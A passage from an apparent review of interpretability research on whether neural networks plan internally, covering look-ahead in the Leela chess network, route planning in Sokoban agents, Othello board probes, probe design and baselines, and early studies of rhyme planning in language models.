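These proposals can be combined with controls. Before using a class of mappings to claim that the maze network does not search, a researcher could test the class on a network built to compare routes, an untrained network and a lookup table. The class is too strict if it yields no match in the first, and too permissive if it yields a match in either of the others. Even if it passes all three checks, a null result in the maze network would support a claim only about the algorithms tested. For example, finding no match for an algorithm that compares two routes would not rule out the procedure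 that blocks off dead ends, which plans a route without comparing alternatives.

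## What finding a plan took in chess and Sokoban networks

The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from networks that play chess and Sokoban. Both games have exact rules, and for many positions researchers know the best plan before they look inside the network. They used that knowledge to choose which positions to test, where in the network to look, and what form the probes should take. The more they needed this knowledge to find a plan, the weaker the evidence against planning when researchers who lack such knowledge find nothing.

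### Choosing the positions

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search run by ordinary software. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied only the network that proposes moves, without the tree search. This network, Leela for short, is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It chooses a move in a single forward pass and plays far better than most amateurs. Its developers trained it on the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so it could in principle have learned amortized planning, choosing moves without looking ahead itself.

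To find a future move inside Leela, the researchers had to know which move to look for. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of play. They count every turn by either side as a move, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's follow-up. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

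- A much smaller chess network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of the player's moves in the line more than a 10% probability. This made it less likely that simple heuristics were enough.
- Leela gave each of those moves a probability of at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, were left. In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan why the opponent's reply had to be obvious. If the opponent had two good replies, the player's follow-up would depend on which one the opponent chose, and the researchers would not know which follow-up to look for.

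Activation patching also needs a second, closely matched position. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a bishop. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to under 10% but had little effect on the small network's. From these they chose the one that changed the small network's preferences least. The chosen changes therefore tend to matter for reasons that a weak player misses. The researchers set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on interpretability results, so they probably did not select for the effect they later found.

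### The landing square of a future move

Leela keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its last step scores a move using only the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers would store future moves on the same squares. They patched one square at a time, at every layer, and measured the fall in the log odds of the winning move:

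log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that Leela gives the move. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers set aside that square, the first move's landing square and the altered square, and took the largest effect among the other 61 in each puzzle. It averaged only 0.55.

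They then patched each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn. L12H12, head 12 in layer 12, had by far the largest effect. It often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, where that information can influence the immediate choice. Setting that single connection to zero changes one of about 1.5 million attention weights, yet it lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles.

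Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the future move. The researchers identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from reading the square where the rook would land, except to connect it with the square the rook would leave. This kind of ablation lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is good evidence of look-ahead, because a network that had merely learned that the landing square was important would be less likely to use the heads for the right piece to process it.

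Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. They copied its form from L12H12, so it compares each candidate square with the landing square of the first move, which they read from Leela's output:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_f) + c

Here h_y is the activations on candidate square y, h_f is the activations on the first move's landing square, and U, V and c are learned in training. The probe was 92% accurate after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

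These experiments show that Leela looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues point out that they did not test whether it compares different lines, so their results leave open whether it searches.

### Moves that patching missed

Patching the landing square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had no unusual effect, and neither did patching the squares that pieces leave. The third move makes sense only after the reply, so a network that looks that far ahead might be expected to represent the reply too. Jenner and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look any worse.

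In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) trained probes that read the opponent's second and fourth moves from Leela's activations with high accuracy. But patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle where those squares were distinct from the player's. Leela may use the information indirectly, as Cruz suggests, or not at all. Patching alone would not have revealed that Leela represents the opponent's replies.

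Cruz also found that the mechanism varies with the type of position. He sorted puzzles into coded types by which moves land on the same square. In type 112, the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's follow-up lands elsewhere, while in type 123 all three moves land on different squares. L12H12 was the most important head in type 112. Type 111 depended more on two heads in layer 11, and in types 122 and 123 no head stood out.

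The original filter happened to favour puzzles where the mechanism is easiest to find. The first two moves land on the same square in 47% of the unfiltered puzzles but in 83% of those that Jenner and colleagues kept, probably because the small network is bad at finding sacrifices. In the remaining 17%, all the effects they measured were weaker, and zeroing the connection from the third move's square to the first's had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095 connections in L12H12 together.

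Results were weaker for longer lines. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in type 11223 but hardly any in type 11233, where the fourth move, made by the opponent, lands on the same square. For the seventh move, patching had a small effect and the probe did only slightly better than on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. It could also be near the limit of what probes and patching can detect, since they would give the same weak results if Leela represented distant moves in a less accessible form.

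To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz needed puzzles with two first moves that Leela rated about equally good. Each move had to lead to nearly forced play, and all the important squares had to be distinct. About 600 of 4,062,423 puzzles qualified. In these, patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other, as it should if Leela compares the lines. Jenner told Filan about a similar but informal test on a few puzzles with two ways to start a winning sequence. Interfering with either one left Leela's evaluation of the position high, but interfering with both lowered it.

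This is the best evidence that Leela searches, but it is much more limited than the evidence that Leela looks ahead. The published patching results cover groups of 36 to 111 puzzles, and Cruz accepts that they cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A random sample of chess puzzles would have contained almost none that the test could use.

Even among the filtered puzzles, some show no effect in any of the original experiments. When Filan asked whether Leela does not look ahead on these puzzles or the methods fail to detect it, Jenner said it was hard to know. Jenner's best guess was that look-ahead always runs to some extent, but that heuristics sometimes determine the move on their own, so ablating the look-ahead changes nothing. If so, the null results correctly indicate that look-ahead did not determine the move, but it would be wrong to conclude from them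 that the network was not looking ahead.

### Wrong moves with the look-ahead intact

Jenner and colleagues discarded the puzzles that Leela got wrong, since they had no reason to expect the network to represent the best line in those cases. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied those failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They applied Leela's output step to the activations at each earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many of the failed puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move, but the final layers replaced it.

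With filters like the original ones, the researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 that Leela solved. They then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten ones:

- Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect.
- Zeroing the single connection in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
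- The probe read the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than they did on solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the winning move's lower initial probability, which could not fall as far.

A learned preference for safe play appears to override the winning move. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela chooses a quiet move instead in 68.3%. The preference did not come from a training objective that rewards the wrong move. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on these positions, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move.

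They tested the explanation by using ordinary positions to calculate a direction that increases how much Leela's choices reduce the opponent's threats, then steering the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same steering, it also solved about a third of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved before, so a recovered answer need not have come from look-ahead. An ablation test linked look-ahead to the answer more directly. The researchers took forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move was still the top choice one layer before the end. Cutting the connection in L12H12 stopped that move from being the top choice in 29.9% of them.

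Failure on a task is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks the mechanism for it. Almost a quarter of the forgotten puzzles are mates in two, which a player can solve by looking one step past the opponent's reply. A tester who watched Leela miss them could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it does not look ahead. Look-ahead may not be intact in Leela's other failures, though, because Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela had solved at some layer and whose later moves it finds once it reaches those positions.

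### Guessing the form of a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in this research share a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers that run three times per game step, and its activations form a grid with the same layout as the board. Training rewards the network for solving levels and gives it no explicit model of the game. Its behaviour already suggested planning, because it solves more levels when it runs for a few extra steps before moving.

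Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, first guessed that the network's plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". They let the network play each level to the end and used its actions to label the squares for their probes.

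Linear probes predicted both facts far more accurately from the network's activations than similar probes did from the board itself. A probe given only the activations at one square did almost as well as one also given those at the eight surrounding squares, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

Next, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and its vector for the right direction at the start of the long route. This made the network move the player along the long route in 90 to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, and push a box along it in 56 to 81%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 4 to 34%, so the network does use the information that the probes read.

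The evidence for search was more impressionistic. Bush and colleagues plotted the probe readings as the network ran and saw several routes at a time grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. Some routes ran into an obstacle and were replaced by others. They compared this to bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal until the two paths meet.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) splits the Sokoban finding into separately testable claims, including that the network predicts several steps ahead, that a spatially local probe can recover the representations, that the network revises inferior routes, and that it extends several partial plans in parallel. As with the components of search, a null result on one claim does not rule out the others.

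### A null result overturned in the same network

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another network of this design, with 1.29 million parameters, and used the square-by-square probes. They noticed that early in a level, the network sometimes moves the player in a circle without touching a box. When they made the network pause for the same number of steps instead, it usually went on to play the same moves, which suggests that the circles serve to give it more time to compute.

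The researchers considered it conclusive that the network represents a plan and acts on it, but they reported very little internal evidence of search. They could not find two plans represented at once, or anything like a value that would decide between plans, so they could not rule out heuristics that span several steps. A sparse autoencoder did not help either. Its best features matched the network's next action less closely than some of the network's own channels (grids with one activation for each square) did.

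In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues went through the same network channel by channel. It has 96 of them, and inspection by hand gave this division:

| Role | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box | 20 |
| Future path of the player | 10 |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 |
| Next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No label found | 21 |

After identifying the 59 path channels, the researchers could read much of the planning procedure from the weights between those channels. These weights extend a route one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. A wall produces negative activations, which spread back along the route and erase it. Another route can then grow in its place. If there are two possible routes for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the stronger one dominates.

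In a level with two equally good routes, the channels represented both at the first step, and one became dominant within about two more steps. When the researchers removed the weights through which the channels suppress each other, both routes stayed active. The network already contained the simultaneous plans that the team had looked for in 2024, along with a mechanism for choosing between them.

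Two details may help explain why the probes missed this. The researchers trained the probes without the first five steps of every level because the plan was still forming then, but this competition took place during those steps. The probes also drew on channels that merely correlate with the plan. For the player's movements, interventions changed the action as intended in 20.7% of cases when made through the probe and 53.2% when made through the path channels.

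The 2025 account is still incomplete. To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of the gap, because doing it to a random 37 path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

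The 57.6% is the figure that matters for showing that the network plans. Anyone claiming that the network has no second planning mechanism would have to account for the 10.5% and for the 21 unlabeled channels, even though the researchers judge those channels to be of little use. The researchers also cannot explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

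Four more networks trained from different random starting points had similar channels and weights, so the mechanism is not a fluke of one training run. The mutual suppression appeared after about 19 million training steps out of 2 billion, so a null result just before then would soon have been out of date.

### What less informed tests would have reported

The 2024 Sokoban study shows that researchers can miss a plan by probing for the wrong features. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes for the direction of each box, which box the player would push next, and which target would receive it. The last two are reasonable things for a plan to contain. Interventions through the box-direction probe had the intended effect in 43.7% of cases on average, compared with 5.5% for the next box and 4.6% for the next target. A team that had tried only the next-box and next-target probes would have found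 almost no sign that the network acts on a plan.

Researchers would lack most of this help with a language model, which has no board to show where a plan should be and seldom has a single best continuation to look for. Jenner told Filan that planning in language models might look quite different from planning in chess, which is an unusually clean case. A detection rate measured on Leela or the Sokoban network would therefore overstate how sensitive the same tools are elsewhere.

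The table lists each finding, the knowledge or guesses behind it, and the conclusion that a less informed test would have led to. The entry for the probe is a guess, but the others follow from results in these studies.

| Finding | What the researchers knew or guessed | Report without it |
|---|---|---|
| Leela represents its follow-up move | The best line in each puzzle; that Leela stores moves on their landing squares | No unusual effect, from patching the squares that pieces leave |
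| L12H12 carries the follow-up back to the first move | Which puzzles to use | No head stands out, in puzzles where all three moves land on different squares |
| A probe finds the follow-up's landing square with 92% accuracy | The first move's landing square; the form of L12H12 | Probably a lower accuracy |
| Leela weighs two lines | How to pick 600 suitable puzzles out of 4 million | Look-ahead along a single line |
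| Leela looks ahead in puzzles it gets wrong | Which squares and which head to test, from puzzles it gets right | No look-ahead, because Leela misses mates in two |
| The Sokoban network acts on stored routes | That a plan is a direction for each square | Almost no effect, from probes for the next box and target |
| The Sokoban network chooses between routes | Which channels carry routes | A plan, but very little evidence of search |

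## Why a probe can fail to find a plan that is there

In the Sokoban network, probes for the next box and the next target missed a plan that the network was acting on, because the network stores the plan as directions on squares. A probe can miss a plan for several other reasons, most of which come from how researchers build and train the probe.

### Training a linear probe

A linear probe turns a list of activations h into a probability for each possible answer:

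p = softmax(Wh + b)

Each row of W gives a weighted sum of the activations for one answer, b adds a constant to each sum, and softmax converts the results into probabilities. The probe that predicts the maze network's cell three moves ahead is trained on activations from thousands of mazes, each set labelled with the cell the network later occupied. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(correct answer), while the network's own weights stay fixed.

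Accuracy on new mazes means little without a baseline. If the network is in cell 12 after three moves in 40% of mazes, a probe that always predicts "cell 12" is 40% accurate. A stricter baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the maze itself, or on the activations of a copy of the network with random weights. Those activations still carry some information about the maze, even though the copy has learned nothing.

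*Before the Choice* (2026) shows why a probe may need to be compared with a stronger baseline than chance. It tested whether a language model choosing between two actions in a graph problem also represents a later step. The probe scored 2.0%, while a baseline without access to activations scored 19.5% using seven features of the text and the action the model chose. A probe that scored 15% might have looked impressive compared with chance, even though it would have done worse than this baseline.

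### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves with legal moves. The network never saw a board. Its 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so it wasn't trained to play well, but its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The current board is a good test for probes, though it is not a plan, because researchers know exactly what is on it after every move.

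Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% in every layer, not much better than the 26.7% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the random network. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

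Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They asked whether each disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), and the linear probe's error fell to 0.4%. Their figures for the older probes differ somewhat from the original ones:

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
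|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports 99.5% accuracy with the new labels.

Some arithmetic explains why the labels matter so much. Let s be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with black as +1 and white as −1, is then

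colour = s × t

The network stores s, which marks whether a piece belongs to the player to move, along a direction. To read the piece's colour from that direction, a probe needs a positive weight on black's turns and a negative weight on white's turns. If t marks whose turn it is, no fixed weighted sum of s and t gives the right colour for all four combinations of their values, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute the colour as the product of s and t.

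About 53% of the squares in the data are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would have an error rate of about 24%. The linear colour probes probably learned little more than which squares were empty.

The original null result was correct about colour but misleading about the board. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses the "mine" and "yours" directions. When they added these directions to the activations to flip a disc, the network's predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. They unexpectedly found that the network encodes which discs each move flips, which someone working from a list of natural board features might not have tested for.

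A probe can miss a plan if it is trained to predict the network's future actions, which are the most obvious target. Bush and colleagues trained probes on the whole grid of the Sokoban network's activations to predict its action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 parameters each but only slightly outperformed a baseline trained on the board. The square-by-square probes, with 64 times fewer parameters, did far better at predicting the directions that make up the plan. Bush and colleagues explain that the activations can contain several planned paths, and it is usually unclear which one the agent will follow.

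### Wrong place, wrong form, wrong inputs

Even with the right target, a probe can read the wrong layer or position. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) studied when information about the next paragraph appears in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. They copied its activations at one token into a run with almost no context, let the model continue writing, and measured how similar the result was to the real next paragraph. Over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity averaged 0.12 just before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. A test on the last word of the paragraph would have found almost nothing. That null result could be correct for that position, since the model may not yet have settled on the next topic, but it would not show that the information is missing at the next token.

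A plan can also be encoded in the relation between two positions. In Leela, for example, the successful probe multiplied the activations on two squares together. Suppose the maze network marks its chosen junction by writing the same pattern there and at the starting cell, and uses a different pattern in each maze. Neither copy alone would show which junction was chosen. A linear probe that reads both positions would still fail, because it can add the two patterns but cannot check whether they match.

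Too little data can make a probe fail even when the target and position are right. With 512 activations and 49 cells, a linear probe has about 25,000 weights. If it trains on only 1,000 mazes, it can fit coincidental patterns in them and then do badly on new ones. Nanda and colleagues' Othello probes kept improving until they had around 100,000 training samples. Training itself can also fail. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that some of its probes did not train reliably on one set of problems, and treats this as a failure of the probes, not as evidence that the model lacks the information.

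Finally, the inputs may not require any planning. *Where's the Plan?* trained linear probes to predict future tokens in general text. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies, in every layer of all three models tested. The paper uses this result as a negative control for its work on rhyming couplets, where probes do detect the coming rhyme. Someone who tested only general text could easily have concluded that these models do not represent specific words that far in advance.

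### What a stronger probe learns by itself

The Othello result suggests using nonlinear probes as a remedy, but a powerful probe, like an unrestricted mapping, can do the task itself. It could learn to solve mazes and then produce a route even if the network had only copied its input.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so the probe had to memorize them. They define a probe's selectivity as

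selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a percentage point and made the probe much better at memorizing. Shrinking the hidden layer restored most of the selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably help, although it was then the most popular way to constrain probes.

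A control task is useful only if it tests for a shortcut the probe could be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier states recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well by reading only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than their controls.

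*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its method, which prompts a language model to do the labelling, reached 74% accuracy on randomly assigned parts of speech, even though other tests suggested that it was highly selective. Memorizing a label for each word requires reading the word's identity from the activations, so accuracy on random labels partly reflects how easy the identity is to read.

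Selectivity protects against false detections, but showing absence requires ruling out missed plans. A weak probe's null result does not rule out encodings that the probe can't read. A strong probe could rule out more of them, but it may never produce a null result, because it can compute the route from any activations that preserve the maze. Subtracting a baseline does not solve this, because if the strong probe solves 99% of mazes from the input alone, it will also score about 99% on the network's activations, whether or not they contain a route. The most useful probe is strong enough to read the encodings that a network might plausibly use, but too weak to compute the route from the input.

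### Future tokens in language models

Language models have no game board to probe, so researchers have mostly tried to predict later text. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how well tokens beyond the next one can be predicted from a single hidden state in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For example, the next token after "Madison Square Garden is located in" is "New", and the question was whether the state at "in" also contains information about "York".

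"Future Lens" compared linear models with a method that copies a hidden state into a new run of GPT-J, after a learned ten-token prompt optimized to bring out information about later tokens. At its best layer, the learned prompt predicted the token after next with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline, which uses only how often tokens follow each other. The linear models did much worse than the learned prompt. At layer 14, when the last token of context had four or more characters, their accuracy was about 24%, compared with 52% for the learned prompt. Linear probes alone would have suggested that the hidden state holds little more information about the token after next than bigram statistics provide.

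The comparison favors the learned prompt, though. According to the paper's formulas, GPT-J receives the intervening token "New" before it predicts "York", while the linear models get only the hidden state. GPT-J's later layers can also compute part of the prediction themselves, which is the usual problem with a strong probe. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the figures are weak evidence about text that it predicts poorly.

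If a probe can read future tokens from a model's activations, the model may have prepared for those tokens, or the information may be a by-product of predicting the next one. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls the first explanation pre-caching and the second breadcrumbs. In ordinary training, an error at a later token also adjusts how the model processes earlier ones, which rewards it for storing information it will need later. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without that adjustment. They measured how much pre-caching helps by how much worse a myopic model performs than an ordinary one, a difference called the myopia gap.

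They first built a task that demands pre-caching. At each position n, a small transformer receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and has to output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

The efficient strategy is to compute sin(10xₙ) as soon as xₙ arrives, even though the output at that position never uses it. With p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that no later output will use it either. The ordinary model learned to store it anyway and had an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes could recover sin(10xₙ) after the first layer. The correlation between x and sin(10x) is nearly zero, so a linear probe could not have computed this value from the input.

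The myopia gap was small in natural language. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training (lower is better). A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, even though its training did not reward preparing for later positions. Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of that benefit in this model.

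Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew steadily from the 70-million-parameter model up, and they consider pre-caching non-negligible in the largest. A null result in a small model is therefore weak evidence about a big one. The experiments took models that had already gone through ordinary training and fine-tuned them on passages of only 64 tokens, so they could not have detected preparation over longer stretches. Pre-caching also differs from look-ahead, because a plan helps choose the present output and a stored sin(10xₙ) does not.

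### Measuring shared information without a probe

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried to avoid the problems of probes by measuring mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if A and B are independent. If both are fair coin flips that always match, it is one bit.

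Raw activations have too many dimensions for this formula, so the researchers first trained an auxiliary network to compress them. It replaces all the activations from the prompt with one of 256 codes, chosen so that a decoder can rebuild the activations as well as possible. A similar network assigns one of 64 codes to the final-layer activations at each later token. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together, calculated the mutual information, and divided it by the largest value in the same experiment.

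They applied this to small models they had trained. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's code shared the most information with the state that produces the next token, and about a fifth as much with the state ten tokens later. On a path-finding task, where the model reads a list of connections and writes a route from node 1 to node 2, the shared information stayed high along the route. On short routes, the prompt's code shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first, perhaps because the model works backwards from the goal. In models trained only to predict the next token, the code shared more information with a correct route the model did not use than with a decoy, 7.6 times as much on short routes and 1.45 times as much on longer ones.

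Their probes were much less informative. Two-layer networks trained on the prompt's activations predicted the next token well but did not clearly beat random guessing on any later token. Other probes, trained to predict later hidden states, had similar errors at every distance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues ran these probes only on the grammar task. There, mutual information revealed a smooth decline where the probes gave no clear pattern, but this does not show that the probes missed a plan. The path-finding task would have been a better test of that.

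The measure has its own weaknesses. On the short path-finding task, it reduces an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes, which can carry at most eight bits. Compression can destroy shared information but can't create it, so a value near zero for the codes does not show that the activations themselves share nothing. The method ranked cases correctly in tests where the researchers knew the true mutual information, but they warn against interpreting its absolute values. It also averages over many prompts, so it would miss a model that planned only occasionally.

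A high value can mislead as well. Estimates from a finite sample are too high on average, by roughly

(K_A − 1)(K_B − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

for K_A and K_B possible codes and N samples. (The paper's appendix gives this bias a negative sign, which must be a mistake, since the estimate for two independent variables can never fall below their true value of zero.) With 256 and 64 codes and 100,000 samples, two unrelated variables would appear to share about 0.12 bits. The result on unused routes also has a simpler possible explanation. Every correct route passes through a neighbour of the goal, while the decoys never reach it. A model that only marked the goal's neighbours could produce a ratio above one without representing a whole second route.

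### Readable content that is not a plan

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim based on probes, that language models plan at least part of their response as soon as they read the prompt. They trained small nonlinear probes on the activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict features of the whole response. These included its length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, and whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probes did better than random guessing on all the classification tasks, and most still worked on prompts from a different dataset. Within each family of models, larger ones gave better results.

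I don't think these findings establish planning. A model that represents how difficult a maths problem is will have activations that predict the number of steps in its solution and whether its answer will be correct, even if it has never worked out any of the steps. This is the breadcrumbs explanation again, and beating random guessing doesn't rule it out. A probe trained on the text of the prompt would be a fairer comparison, since the prompt alone gives a lot of information about how long the answer will be.

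*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* sets a higher standard, similar to Hanna and Ameisen's. Steering against a feature for the future word must also change the words leading up to it. For example, an animal in a story would count as planned only if suppressing its feature early changed the sentences before the animal appears.

Probes may also detect something more immediate than their labels suggest. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* looked at points in a model's written reasoning just before it mentions a possible answer. On two sets of problems, the answer about to be mentioned, rather than the final answer, was a strong alternative explanation for what the probes detected. On another benchmark, the final answer was the stronger signal, but the paper notes that even this does not show when the model committed to it.

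### What a null result does exclude

*Before the Choice* shows how to turn a failed probe into a useful null result. After its first probe failed, a follow-up found that the design had made the probe insensitive to the identities of its labels, so the failure was not evidence about the model. A revised probe could decode the continuation that the model chose but found no additional signal for the one it did not choose. The successful decoding is a positive control, because it shows that the probe can detect a continuation that is present. The paper calls the finding exploratory and limits it to that type of decoder.

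Suppose a linear probe on the maze network predicts the cell three moves ahead with 40% accuracy on 2,500 new mazes, the same as the baseline. Suppose it also finds a route that the researcher has planted at the same layer and position, in a form the network might plausibly use. This is decent evidence that the network does not store that cell linearly there in most mazes. But if the network stored the cell in 3% of mazes and the probe read it perfectly in those, accuracy in those mazes would rise from 40% to 100%, and overall accuracy would rise by only 1.8 percentage points. That is within the margin of error, which is about two points for 2,500 mazes. The null result therefore can't rule out that the network plans in 3% of mazes, even at the layer and position tested and in a form the probe can read.

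## Five studies of planning in rhymed couplets

The second line of a rhymed couplet has to make sense and end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first. A language model can improvise, choosing the rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it can plan, settling on a rhyme before it starts the line and choosing the earlier words to lead up to it. The finished couplet may be the same either way. Since 2025, five studies have examined the internals of models to determine which method they use, with results ranging from planning in every model tested to no sign of it.

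### "Rabbit" and "habit"

Researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the outputs of several layers. Working back from "rabbit", they found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the features had influenced the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

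The researchers also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tries to extend these findings to small open models and separates them into three claims: that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the line break, and that features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The first claim by itself is compatible with improvisation, because that position could be the token just before the rhyme.

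Even in Claude, the Anthropic researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Claude had not planned in the other poems or had planned words for which the transcoder had no features.

### The same couplet in Gemma-2-2B

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tests the carrot couplet on the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. It counts a feature as planning for a later word if the feature meets two criteria:

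- **Future-token encoding.** When the researchers pass the feature's direction through the model's output step, the later word is among the top candidates.
- **Precursor influence.** Subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the planned word, and removes the planned word from the output.

A feature that encodes the word but affects the output only just before the word appears counts as improvisation.

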